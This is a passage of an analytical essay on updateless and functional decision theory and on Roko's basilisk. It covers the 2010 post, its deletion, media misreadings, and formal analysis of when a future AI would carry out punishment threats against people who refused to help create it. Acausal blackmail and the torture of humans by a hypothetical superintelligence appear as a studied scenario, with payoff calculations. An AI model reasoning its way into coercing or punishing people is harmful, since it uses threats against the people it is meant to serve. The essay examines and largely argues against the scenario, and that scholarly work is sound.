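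$$\pi^*=\underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{o\in O} P(o \text{ if } \pi)\cdot U(o)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy and $P$ is the prior. The agent finds the best policy $\pi^*$ and takes the action it prescribes for the observation she has made.

Choosing a policy helps when copies of an agent observe different things. Suppose one copy wakes in a red room and another in a blue room, and they win a prize if they press different buttons. A copy who chooses only her own act has to guess what the other will press. If both look for the best policy and break ties the same way, they will settle on the same policy, such as pressing left in the red room and right in the blue room, and win.

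The theory still had large gaps. Dai gave the agent a "mathematical intuition" for judging what would follow from each output, but said that how to handle mathematical uncertainty was an open problem. He also had no method for translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

### The formula of functional decision theory

Functional decision theory, the 2017 successor to timeless decision theory, treats the choice as the output of a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares write it in the same notation as causal decision theory, which makes the differences easy to see:

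$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a\in A}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{Act}=a),\ \mathrm{Obs}=x\big)$$

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a\in A}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

In both lines, $P$ is the agent's probabilities, $G$ is her graph of what depends on what, $x$ is what she has observed, $V$ is the utility of the outcome, $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, and "do" is the surgery described earlier. The underlined expression names the graph node for the output of this same function on these same inputs. This self-reference is harmless because the agent can have a node for her answer before she knows what the answer is.

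As in timeless decision theory, the surgery is on the output of the agent's reasoning, not on her physical act, but the term "Obs = $x$" is gone. A causal agent takes what she sees as given, while a functional agent uses it to identify which node to set, since "what I do on seeing a full box" and "what I do on seeing an empty box" are separate nodes.

This settles what the phrase "rest of universe" left unclear in the 2009 formula. The functional agent doesn't hold her observations fixed, so she pays both the driver and in counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that they don't need the test of ratifiability that Yudkowsky had planned to add in 2010. In a footnote they say they would prefer the agent to choose among policies, as in the revised updateless theory, though this makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

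Their example of setting aside an observation is a Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes, much like Gibbard and Harper's. The predictor puts the million in box B only if it forecasts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. She sees both boxes full. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, and she would take the $1,000 on seeing box B empty, her sums are:

- Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
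- Take the $1,000: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she leaves the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has exactly the same structure as the hitchhiker's, with the full box in place of the rescue. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing misleads them, perhaps because cheating someone who saved your life seems wrong. They may be right, but it is equally possible that paying the driver looks rational only because it is decent.

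They also argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as though you had precommitted. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, reject this.

Like the 2009 rule, the new formula does not specify where the agent gets her graph, which Yudkowsky and Soares call perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They expect people to manage with rough methods in the meantime, as mathematicians do when they reason about what would follow from a conjecture that may be false. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) used the theory to answer counterexamples to both older theories.

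### The bomb

In the transparent boxes case, the agent gives up $1,000 and still leaves with a million. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case called Bomb, in which the agent stands to lose far more. You must take one of two open boxes. The Left box holds a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to predict which box you would take, and put the bomb in Left only if it predicted Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note explaining that it predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict your choices again.

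MacAskill says that functional decision theory recommends taking Left. If your decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, so there would almost certainly be no bomb and you would save \$100. Judged by the prior probabilities, someone whose policy is to take Left has a $10^{-24}$ chance of burning to death, while someone whose policy is to take Right almost always loses \$100. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse for you than losing $10^{26}$ dollars. An agent who cared that much about staying alive could follow the theory and take Right, but a defender of the theory can't rely on this, because a critic can always make the predictor more reliable.

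MacAskill thinks choosing the bomb in this case breaks a basic rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring, you should choose the act that brings you the most. The rule applies here because you can see the bomb, so you have that certainty.

Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, defended the recommendation in comments on MacAskill's post. He judges an agent by her expected utility under the prior that defines the problem. By that standard, objecting to Left once the bomb is visible is like a gambler calling a bet at a trillion trillion to one irrational because it lost. In the problem as stated, people who would take Left hardly ever see a bomb there. Demski adds that anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it, and that the fair test is how they do across all the situations that process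 could have produced.

The comparison with gambling is not quite exact, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the person looking at the bomb can still take Right. Demski has shown that Left is best by a consistent standard, but MacAskill asks why someone looking at the bomb should care about that standard.

MacAskill also gave an everyday example against judging by the prior. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He took Demski's standard to recommend avocado. Demski replied that the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever you turn out to like. This is surely right, and it is the same point as in Dai's urn example.

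Another commenter pointed out that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, so finding a bomb there means the predictor erred, and updateless decision theory says to take Right. If it did see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. A selfish person might reason that her choice doesn't matter to her if she is the simulation, but that taking Left will burn her if she is real, so she should take Right. Updateless decision theory can't express this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in a history is "me". The commenter accepted that this version of the objection works for human beings.

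### Whether to judge acts or policies

The dispute about Bomb stems from a disagreement over what a theory of rational choice should assess. MacAskill says it should assess acts, but he is willing to assess dispositions too, and suggests a "global" causal theory that applies the causal test to each separately. Under this theory, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act for an agent even though the right disposition for her is to cooperate, for example when other people can tell what she is like.

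Demski answers with a version of Yudkowsky's argument that followers of the older theories would often switch if they could. He also restates the dispute in terms of game theory. If you draw a decision problem as a tree of moves, you can look for the strategy with the best expected result from the root, or you can also require it to be best from every point the agent might reach. Updateless decision theory requires only that the strategy be best from the root.

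*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a forum essay from July 2026, tries to separate two questions that the debate tends to mix. The first, which divides causal from evidential theorists, is which links between an act and the world count. The second is whether the agent sets aside what she has observed. The essay suggests treating the second as a question of keeping a commitment that your past self would have made. Someone could then take Left in Bomb while agreeing that the act is irrational. This makes the behaviour easier to understand but gives up the claim that Yudkowsky and Soares most wanted to defend, and the essay's author says they prefer a different framing. The essay names the philosopher Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which tells you to do as you would have bound yourself to do, as the closest academic relative.

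The case for functional decision theory rests heavily on the claim that its followers do better. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often make such claims without saying what doing well means, and gives Levinstein and Soares as an example. He measures a theory by how a population would fare if an outside intervention made everyone in it follow that theory. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is one he proposes, in which each agent chooses the act that she estimates would get her personally the most. A measure like this could favour either functional decision theory or its rivals, depending on whether the intervention comes before or after a predictor examines people.

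The blogger Bentham's Bulldog attacks functional decision theory more bluntly in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). In one of his cases, everyone is asleep, and a predictor that is right 99.9% of the time wakes you only if it forecasts that thirty years later you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. He says the theory requires you to cut off the leg, even though you gained everything you could from being disposed to do so thirty years earlier. He grants that the disposition is worth having but denies that this makes the act rational. He also says that no academic decision theorist holds the theory, not even Levinstein. He is an opponent, so his count may not be neutral, but the theory certainly has far more supporters on LessWrong than in philosophy departments.

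Bentham's Bulldog and MacAskill also argue that the theory is too vague to recommend anything, because nobody has said when two physical processes run the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator whose answers have a minus sign exactly when ours don't. It may be computing something different or using the sign differently, and he thinks no further fact settles which. He also points out that a predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tended to take one box and the English two. Such a predictor doesn't run anything like your function, so the theory would seem to recommend taking both boxes. Demski is willing to accept that for very crude predictors, but concedes that the lack of an account of logical dependence is a serious problem.

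Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that no new decision theory is needed. He holds that you should take both boxes against predictors that could really exist, which exploit statistical patterns in how people choose. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, as functionalists about the mind believe, you can't tell whether you are the real participant or the simulated one. Your choice might then cause the prediction, so causal decision theory itself recommends taking one box.

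By the same reasoning, a causal theorist might pay in counterfactual mugging. If the predictor runs one simulation, and only when the coin lands tails, then someone who hears the request has an even chance of being the simulation, and paying has an expected value of $499,500. This argument works only if a simulated person would care about money that goes to the real one. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that a self-interested simulated person would, and adds that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious.

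### After a refusal

Whether the agent updates matters most when it learns that someone has already refused to do what it wanted. A timeless agent in the strict sense takes the refusal as fixed, like everything else it has observed, and considers only what still depends on its output. It may find that punishing the person would only leave it worse off. An updateless agent asks which policy towards people who refuse was best according to its prior, under which this person might still have agreed, and it counts any effect the policy would have had on people who foresaw it. The two agents can therefore respond differently to the same refusal. Functional decision theory doesn't hold observations fixed either, so it agrees with the updateless agent.

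## The 2010 argument that the theory implies punishment

On 23 July 2010, Roko published his argument about punishing such refusals in a LessWrong post called "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The argument was only part of the post, and the title refers to his idea for escaping the punishment.

### What Roko posted

Roko thought the people in danger were donors. The day before, he had written about supporters of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Yudkowsky's research organisation (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Some of them thought its work mattered more than anything else and felt they should give it all they could. RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong, reports in its article *Roko's basilisk* that some donors' partners had threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money. Roko was then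 an intern at the institute.

In the new post, Roko imagined a future in which AI far surpasses human intelligence, this turns out well, and a single benevolent agent ends up in charge. In the central passage, reproduced on LessWrong's wiki page about the argument, he wrote that this agent "may have precommitted to punish" potential donors who had known about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) but had given less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. He argued that the prospect of punishment would lead people to give more, making a good outcome more likely.

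Roko argued that people who had never thought about the problem would be safe, but that those already trying to help were at risk. He guessed that the less generous half of these helpers might find the future "a living hell". He thought that giving more to escape punishment would make things worse, because the agent would be even more likely to want to punish someone who reasoned like that. He admitted that this would be unjust, but called it an "oh-so-very utilitarian" kind of injustice.

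Roko expected this from an agent that its designers had meant to be good. Yudkowsky had proposed that a powerful AI should pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, as far as their wishes would then agree. The proposal was meant to let an AI serve human goals while allowing for moral progress. Yudkowsky has described it as obsolete since 2004, but according to RationalWiki, people were still discussing it in 2010 as a plan for a safe AI.

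The agent's good intentions give it a motive. More than 150,000 people die every day, and a benevolent agent with enough power might have saved many of them if it had existed sooner. Roko thought that an agent pursuing coherent extrapolated volition might therefore threaten donors if it were also an "acausal decision-maker", one that considers links between choices other than cause and effect, as a timeless agent does.

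Roko's solution relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every physically possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe. A donor could firmly commit to giving any lottery winnings to AI research, then buy a ticket. In some branch she would win and donate the money, and Roko argued that this would count as keeping her side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

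Roko suggested the lottery ticket for individual donors, but he advised the people designing the agent not to build it. He wrote in the comments that the institute should replace coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan for a safe AI, with something that couldn't use "negative incentives" on people who were trying to reduce existential risk. His argument against the plan relied on Yudkowsky's own decision theory. Another commenter objected that threats of torture would be more likely to send a mob to the institute's gates than to bring in money, and Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

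### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's page gives a simplified version with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice acts before Bob exists, but she is certain that he will exist one day, and each knows the other's source code. Bob's code makes him do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Because Alice can read this code, it seems that Bob can pressure her before he exists.

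An example with invented numbers shows why Bob might be programmed this way. Suppose Alice can leave Bob \$1,000, being punished by him would be as bad for her as losing \$10,000, and punishing her would cost him \$100. For simplicity, Bob offers no reward.

| Bob's policy if Alice leaves him nothing | What Alice does after reading his code | What Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Punish her | Leaves \$1,000 | \$1,000 |
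| Leave her alone | Leaves nothing | \$0 |

If Bob follows causal decision theory, he treats Alice's choice as fixed. Either she left the money, and he has nothing to punish, or she didn't, and punishing her would cost him \$100 and gain him nothing. So he doesn't punish her whatever she did. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money.

A timeless or updateless Bob can reason differently. To predict him, Alice has to work out what his code will do, so in effect she runs a copy of it in her head. Her choice then depends on his output, much as the predictor's forecast does in Newcomb's problem. If Bob compares the two rows of the table on that basis, punishing is worth \$1,000 more to him than leaving her alone, and he never has to pay the \$100 because she always gives in.

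Roko's case is less clear-cut than this one. Alice has Bob's exact code, but Roko's donors could only guess how the later agent would think. Bob will exist whatever Alice does, whereas the donors were supposed to be helping to create the agent. The Bob on LessWrong's page also rewards Alice if she pays, so he is partly making an offer, but Roko's post mentioned only punishment.

### The six premises

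Roko didn't lay out his argument in steps. A reconstruction needs at least these six premises, with the donor as the target of the threat.

1. The later agent will exist, and it will be able to identify the people who knew about it and punish them. Someone has to build it, and it has to reason in the way that timeless decision theory or one of its successors prescribes. It also needs enough evidence to tell who knew what, and how much they gave. If they have died by then, it would have to simulate them from whatever traces they left and punish the simulations. This would threaten only people who care what happens to a simulation of themselves. RationalWiki observes that many of those whom the argument upset did seem to regard an accurate copy of a person as that same person.

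2. It serves the agent's ends to come into existence sooner, or with greater certainty. An agent with humanity's interests at heart meets this condition if it cares about the people who died before it arrived and if donations really do bring it forward. It must also think that saving them outweighs the suffering of those it punishes, since both matter to it.

3. The target's choice depends on what the agent would really do. Someone who gives money because the idea frightens her might do so whether or not the agent was ever going to punish anyone, and then the agent gains nothing by meaning it. The target has to forecast the agent well enough that she would have kept her money if it were going to leave her alone. Roko thought the agent would single out people who had considered his argument, because they had a better chance of simulating its code in their heads.

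4. The agent counts this dependence as a reason to punish, even after the target has chosen. By then no punishment can cause her to give. The agent would need either a calculation like the one that makes the hitchhiker pay once she is already in the city, or an updateless agent's way of choosing a policy by its prior. Roko's word "precommitted" suggests another possibility, that the agent has somehow bound itself.

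5. The target does best to comply. Let $c$ be what giving would cost her, $H$ the harm the punishment would do her, and $p$ the amount by which giving lowers her chance of suffering it. If nothing else is at stake, she should comply when $pH > c$. A few months after the post, Roko put the chance of coming to harm through such ideas at something like 1 in 500. At that figure, and assuming that giving would make her completely safe, the punishment would have to be more than 500 times as bad for her as losing the money. The premise also requires that no other possible agent is about as likely to punish her for giving in.

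6. No prior refusal by the target defeats the threat. If she had already settled on ignoring threats, and the agent could tell, punishing her would cost it something and change nothing. So the agent's policy has to be logically first, meaning that she must take it as given when she reasons, whatever the order in time. If her refusal is logically first instead, the agent has to take that as given.

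Premise 5 is advice to a single donor who can't prevent the agent from being built. Many people who retell the argument treat this premise as the conclusion, so they present Roko as telling everyone to help build the agent. Roko used it only as a step in the argument, because the threat can't work unless the donor is better off giving in. He didn't want anyone to build an agent that made such threats work, and the institute, unlike the donor, could choose another design.

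### The deletion and the ban

In his reply, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot. He told readers, partly in capital letters, not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive, and to ignore any such threat. He said he was banning the post partly to spare people nightmares. Roko had mentioned that someone at the institute was already having them.

RationalWiki reports that Yudkowsky deleted the post and all its comments within four hours. He left a notice saying that the post had done psychological damage to at least some readers. He thought this would justify removing it even if all the issues it discussed "failed to be true, which is hopefully the case". Roko deleted the rest of his posts and left the site. He came back briefly a few months later to say that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

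The ban lasted until October 2015. Moderators removed new discussions of the subject as they found them, but the deleted comments were generally full of counterarguments, so worried people had trouble finding replies that might have reassured them. The argument got its present name during the ban. One of the original commenters had compared it to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", about an image that destroys the minds of people who see it, and in early 2011 another user called it "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

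In 2014 Yudkowsky gave his own account on Reddit, which LessWrong's page quotes at length. He said he had yelled at Roko "very foolishly". He was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured for thinking it would then post it on the public internet. Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right, and that no agent pursuing coherent extrapolated volition would do such a thing. He was afraid that some other version of the idea might work, and he saw no reason to leave the post up, since he thought reading about the idea could benefit nobody. That year he also argued that nobody on Earth had the knowledge needed to be blackmailed in this way.

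This account is mostly consistent with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010. In the deletion notice he already treated the argument's truth as irrelevant, and in his first reply he doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about such blackmailers knew enough to be in danger. But he also wrote in that reply that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". A reader who saw only that, next to a deleted post, could reasonably have concluded that Yudkowsky took the threat seriously. He later admitted that he should have made clear that he didn't think Roko was right.

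### From an objection to a belief

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage about it to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The passage said that people on LessWrong "really do believe that", which the editor had inferred from Yudkowsky's comments. LessWrong's users couldn't discuss the subject on their own site, so RationalWiki remained the main source on it for several years. LessWrong's page says that RationalWiki's editors thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's plans for AI, when he was criticizing those plans.

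By 2021 RationalWiki had a long separate article that gives two accounts of the argument. Near the top, it compares the argument to Pascal's wager (the argument that you should live as though God exists, because the possible reward and punishment are so large) and says it suggests that people should help fund AI development. Further down, it says that Roko was partly trying to point out a flaw in coherent extrapolated volition, and quotes his request for a different design.

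It is hard to establish how many people on the forum believed the argument. LessWrong's page says that commenters generally rejected it at the time, and quotes a longtime user, Gwern, who said that only a few seemed to take it very seriously. RationalWiki reports that some commenters complained that merely reading the post had made their punishment more likely. It also cites a 2016 survey that asked current and former LessWrong users whether they had ever felt anxious about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 79.4% said no, 11.8% said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 8.8% simply said yes. The survey doesn't measure how many believed the argument, because the respondents were self-selected and people can feel anxious about an argument they think is wrong. It does suggest that the argument had troubled a minority of users.

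Slate covered the argument in a 2014 article by David Auerbach, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach correctly explained that the agent would have a reason to blackmail you only if blackmail would get you to help, so the danger depends on how you would respond, which is close to premises 3 and 5. He was also fairly accurate in saying that Yudkowsky suppressed the subject because he thought the idea dangerous and not because he expected the agent to exist. But Auerbach treated anyone committed to timeless decision theory as exposed to the threat, as though the theory required giving in. He also wrote that at least some LessWrong members believed all the argument's preconditions. According to LessWrong's page, none of the outlets that made claims like this offered any evidence beyond the moderation itself.

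Among later accounts, the blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* describes the argument simply as a "belief" that comes from Yudkowsky's website. IFLScience stays closer to the original argument, quoting Roko's passage and explaining that his agent would still be acting in humanity's interests.

In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko calls the argument popular among rationalists, futurists and effective altruists. In his version, an omnipotent AI might one day decide to punish everyone who had anticipated it and either worked against it or refused to take part, so people would be wise to help build it. This version leaves out the agent's benevolence. It also leaves out the decision theory, so the AI has no reason to punish anyone once it exists. Its conclusion is the advice Roko was arguing against.

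Burneko mainly objects that the argument assumes a dangerous AI will arrive, and so discourages people from deciding together that they don't want one. That is a fair objection to the version he describes, and it would count against premise 1 in any version that simply assumed this. But Roko thought people could still choose what to build, and he wanted them to rule this agent out.

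## Whether the agent would still punish once it exists

By the time Roko's agent exists, the people it might punish have already given their money or kept it. Punishing them would use resources and couldn't change what they did. LessWrong commenters made this objection in 2010, and in 2014 Yudkowsky called it the "most blatant obstacle" to the argument. It is an objection to premise 4, that the agent still has a reason to punish people after they have chosen.

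If the later agent follows causal decision theory, the objection is decisive, as it was for a causal Bob. The agent might still punish someone to frighten people who have yet to decide, but that is ordinary deterrence and doesn't depend on Roko's decision theory.

Being able to precommit would not give a causal agent a reason to punish donors who made up their minds years before it existed. Such an agent would rewrite its own way of deciding before meeting Newcomb's predictor, but only for the sake of effects that come after the rewriting. On its first day, it might turn itself into an agent that carries out threats against anyone who hears of them from then on. Its designers could have built in a policy of punishment while the donors were still deciding, but then the punishment would come from what the designers wanted, not from how the agent reasons.

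A timeless agent can't dismiss Roko's argument so quickly. A causal theorist uses the same reasoning when she defects against her exact copy because she can't affect its choice, and Yudkowsky's theory rejects that reasoning. He acknowledged in 2014 that most challenges to mutual defection are, by implication, also challenges to the obvious reply to Roko. Anyone who accepts his theory therefore needs another reason to think that the agent wouldn't punish people who refused to help.

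### When a policy of punishing pays

Consider one target before she has chosen. Let $h_1$ be the chance that she helps if the agent's real policy is to punish people who refuse, and $h_0$ the chance that she helps if its real policy is to leave them alone. Her help is worth $B$ to the agent, and each punishment costs it $C$. An agent that would punish gets $B$ with probability $h_1$ and pays $C$ with probability $1-h_1$. An agent that wouldn't punish gets $B$ with probability $h_0$ and never pays anything. Punishing is the better policy when

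$$h_1B-(1-h_1)C > h_0B$$

which rearranges to

$$(h_1-h_0)B > (1-h_1)C$$

The comparison is between what the agent gains from extra help and what it expects to give up by punishing people who refuse anyway. If there are many similar targets, both amounts grow in proportion to the number of targets, so that number doesn't affect which is larger.

Suppose that help is worth 100, a punishment costs 10, and a target would help 10% of the time with no threat.

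| Chance she helps if the agent would punish | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does punishing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.11 | 1 | 8.9 | No |
| 0.1 | 0 | 9 | No |

The two sides are equal when $h_1 = (h_0B + C)/(B + C)$, which is about 0.18 here. So the threat has to nearly double the chance of help before it is worth having.

Premise 3 amounts to the claim that $h_1$ is higher than $h_0$. Fear that doesn't depend on the agent's real policy raises both chances equally, so it adds nothing to the gain.

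In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, $h_1$ is 1 and $h_0$ is 0, so Bob loses nothing by his policy because he never has to carry out the threat. This helps to make Roko's argument look strong when people tell it about two agents who can read each other's code. In Roko's own version, though, the threat would often fail, because he guessed that the agent might punish about half of the people who were trying to help.

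The size of $C$ also matters. A very powerful agent might lose almost nothing by punishing someone. If $C$ were 0.1 instead of 10, the expected loss at $h_1 = 0.11$ would be only 0.089, and punishing would be worthwhile. The complaint that punishment wastes resources is therefore fairly weak if the threat has even a slight effect on what people do. If the threat has no effect, punishing is never worthwhile, however small $C$ is.

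### After a refusal is known

Suppose $h_1$ is 0.5 and the target has refused. An agent that holds her refusal fixed leaves her alone, because it would lose 10 by punishing her and nothing by leaving her alone. An agent that follows the policy that was best in advance punishes her and loses 10. Before she chose, punishing refusers was worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45, while leaving them alone was worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. The agent's choice is similar to paying in counterfactual mugging after losing the coin toss.

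Because this second agent chooses by policy, it may punish people after they refuse, but only if the policy of punishing was worth more in advance than leaving them alone. If $h_1$ is 0.11, for example, punishing is worth 11 − 8.9 = 2.1 in advance and leaving people alone is worth 10, so the agent leaves them alone.

A timeless agent could reason either way, depending on whether it takes the refusal as given or treats it as depending on its own output. The same ambiguity arose for the hitchhiker who is already in the city. Yudkowsky's argument about precommitment in *Timeless Decision Theory* supports sticking to the best policy, though it doesn't quite cover Roko's case.

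There are several ways to keep to a choice you would like to settle in advance. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he knows the Sirens' song will change what he wants. A resolute person would keep to the plan without the rope, and so avoid the drawbacks of being tied up. Yudkowsky thinks it is better still to decide in a way that gives the same answer whenever you use it, so that you don't need resolve.

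He then proposes that a need to commit early reveals a fault in someone's way of deciding if people who take a given act get the same outcome no matter when they decided to take it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because the predictor forecasts last-minute decisions as well as those made long before. In such a problem, Yudkowsky argues, an agent who would have committed to an act should simply do it when the time comes. A causal theorist would protest that an early decision causes the good outcome, whereas a late one only accompanies it. Yudkowsky thinks only the outcome should count, but he says at this point in the paper that he hasn't yet argued for this.

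If a target can forecast the later agent equally well no matter when the agent settles on its policy, Roko's case passes the test. An agent that would have committed to punishing refusers should then punish them even if it never made the commitment. But it is easy to say what Newcomb's player would have committed to, because she exists before the predictor acts. Roko's agent didn't exist when the donors chose, so to apply the argument it would have to ask what it would have committed to before it existed, given beliefs it may never have held. That is close to asking which policy was best according to a prior, as an updateless agent does.

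The other difficulty appears in the game that Yudkowsky borrows from McClennen. Row moves first and decides whether to trust Column. If Row trusts, Column gets 4 by taking advantage and 3 by behaving well. Row expects Column to take advantage and so doesn't trust, which leaves each of them with 2. Column would do better if Row knew that Column would behave well. But if Column resolves to behave well and Row can't tell, Row still won't trust, and Column gets 1, less than if it had made no resolution. Yudkowsky therefore doubts that the game passes his test. An agent that resolved to punish refusers, when no one could tell that it had, would be in the same position. It would get no extra help and would use up resources on punishment.

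The 2010 paper supports acting on the policy you would have wanted to commit to, if other people can predict that policy. But a strict reading of the 2009 formula, with the refusal taken as given, supports not punishing the target.

### Threats that have failed

Long before Roko's post, philosophers argued about whether to carry out threats that had failed, mostly threats of nuclear retaliation. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It can't rely on bluffing, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. If it intends to retaliate, the rival will very probably not attack. But if the rival did attack, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. The nation knows that it would then have conclusive moral reasons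 not to retaliate.

Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. We usually judge an intention by the intended act, since that act is normally its only important effect. A deterrent intention also affects what someone else does, and if it works, the intended act never happens. The person who forms it may have no wish to retaliate.

Kavka also concludes that a rational and morally good person can't form this intention, even though it would be right to form it. She can pledge to retaliate, but she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to, and a rational person doesn't intend to act against what she believes she has most reason to do. To acquire the intention, she would have to change her values, perhaps through re-education that left her caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka thinks it could be right for her to corrupt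 herself in this way. She might also hand the decision to someone vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically.

David Gauthier took the opposite view in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984). He held that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is rational to carry it out. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he explains how this was supposed to work. When a threat fails, the person who made it reconsiders her reasons for making it. If those reasons still seem good given what she knew at the time, and she is in the situation she expected to be in if the threat failed, she carries it out. Dworkin defended a similar view about what is permissible in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985). He thought that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

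This is close to the updateless view, since both judge the act by expectations the agent held before she knew the result. It drew similar objections. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis (1984) sided with Kavka, arguing that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different acts, so he could consistently call the first rational and the second irrational. MacAskill later argued similarly against functional decision theory, suggesting that we assess acts and dispositions separately.

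Lewis considered a reply on Gauthier's behalf. To form a real intention to retaliate, you would have to give yourself a desire to retaliate, and retaliating would then be rational because it would satisfy that desire. Lewis answered that it would satisfy one desire that didn't fit with your others, and wouldn't serve your desires as a whole. The same could be true of an otherwise benevolent artificial agent whose designers had given it an urge to punish.

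### Gauthier changes his mind

By 1994 Gauthier no longer thought that rational people would normally carry out failed threats. He reached this view by comparing threats with offers, which he calls assurances.

In Gauthier's example of an offer, your neighbour's crops will be ready to harvest a week after yours. She will help you if she expects you to help her in return. You are about to sell your farm and retire to Florida, so once she has helped you, helping her would take work and bring you no benefit. Gauthier says you should still help her, because you will be better off than if you had never made the offer and had to harvest alone.

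Gauthier's example of a threat concerns a lane that two farmers share. Your neighbour plans to stop helping with the upkeep because she knows you need the lane and would maintain it alone. You threaten to let it fall into disrepair if she stops. If she stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves you without a usable lane, which is worse for you than maintaining it alone, as you would have done if you had never made the threat. Gauthier therefore says you shouldn't carry out the threat.

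Gauthier's rule is roughly that you should keep a commitment if keeping it leaves you better off than you would have been without making one. You should usually keep your side of an offer, because you have to do so only when the other person has given you what you wanted, but the rule usually doesn't support carrying out a threat, since you have to do that only when the threat hasn't worked. Gauthier also thinks that when a threat hasn't worked, you know you were wrong to believe that making it was your best option.

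With a rule like this, timeless decision theory could require an agent to pay the driver without requiring it to carry out a failed threat. A hitchhiker who pays has lost \$1,000 but is much better off than she would be in the desert, while an agent that punishes a refuser is worse off than if it had never planned to punish anyone. The theory would have to take account of what the agent has learned, though, so it wouldn't be fully updateless.

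Kavka's toxin puzzle makes the difference clearer. A rich scholar who is very good at telling what people intend will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes then that you intend to drink a toxin in the morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By morning, drinking it can't affect whether you have the money. Kavka thinks it would be irrational to drink it, while Gauthier thinks you should, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. But if the scholar misjudges you and you wake up to find no money in your account, then by Gauthier's rule you have no reason to drink the toxin, and the agent likewise has no reason to punish someone who has already refused to help create it.

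The rule has a drawback, which Gauthier illustrates with another case about exchanging help. You get 5 if the other person doesn't help you. If she does, and you help her in return, you have an 80% chance of ending up with 8 and a 20% chance of ending up with 0. This is worth 6.4 on average, so you would like to promise to return her help. But by Gauthier's rule, you should break the promise if you are unlucky, since you would then have been better off without it. She can foresee this. She gets 10 if you return her help and nothing if you don't, so helping you is worth only 8 to her on average. She gets 9 by not helping you, so she doesn't help.

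Gauthier's solution is to let people commit to general policies. A firm may lose money by retaliating against one competitor's price cut but still be better off than if it had never had a policy of retaliating. It is then rational for the firm to retaliate. He makes an exception for what he calls an apocalyptic threat, where someone would lose more by carrying it out than they could ever gain from the whole policy. He also suggests that threats might be irrational if everyone were fully rational.

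Roko's agent might appeal to a policy of this kind, since it has many targets. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, with each person's help still worth 100 and each punishment losing the agent 10. Without a threat, 100 people would help and the agent would get 10,000. If 500 help because of the policy, the agent gets 50,000 and loses 5,000 by punishing the rest. The remaining 45,000 is far more than it would get with no policy, so Gauthier's rule would allow the punishments. If only 110 help, punishing the other 890 would leave the agent with 2,100, less than it would get with no policy, so the rule would not allow it to punish them. An agent that had fixed its policy in advance because it expected 500 people to help might still have to punish all 890.

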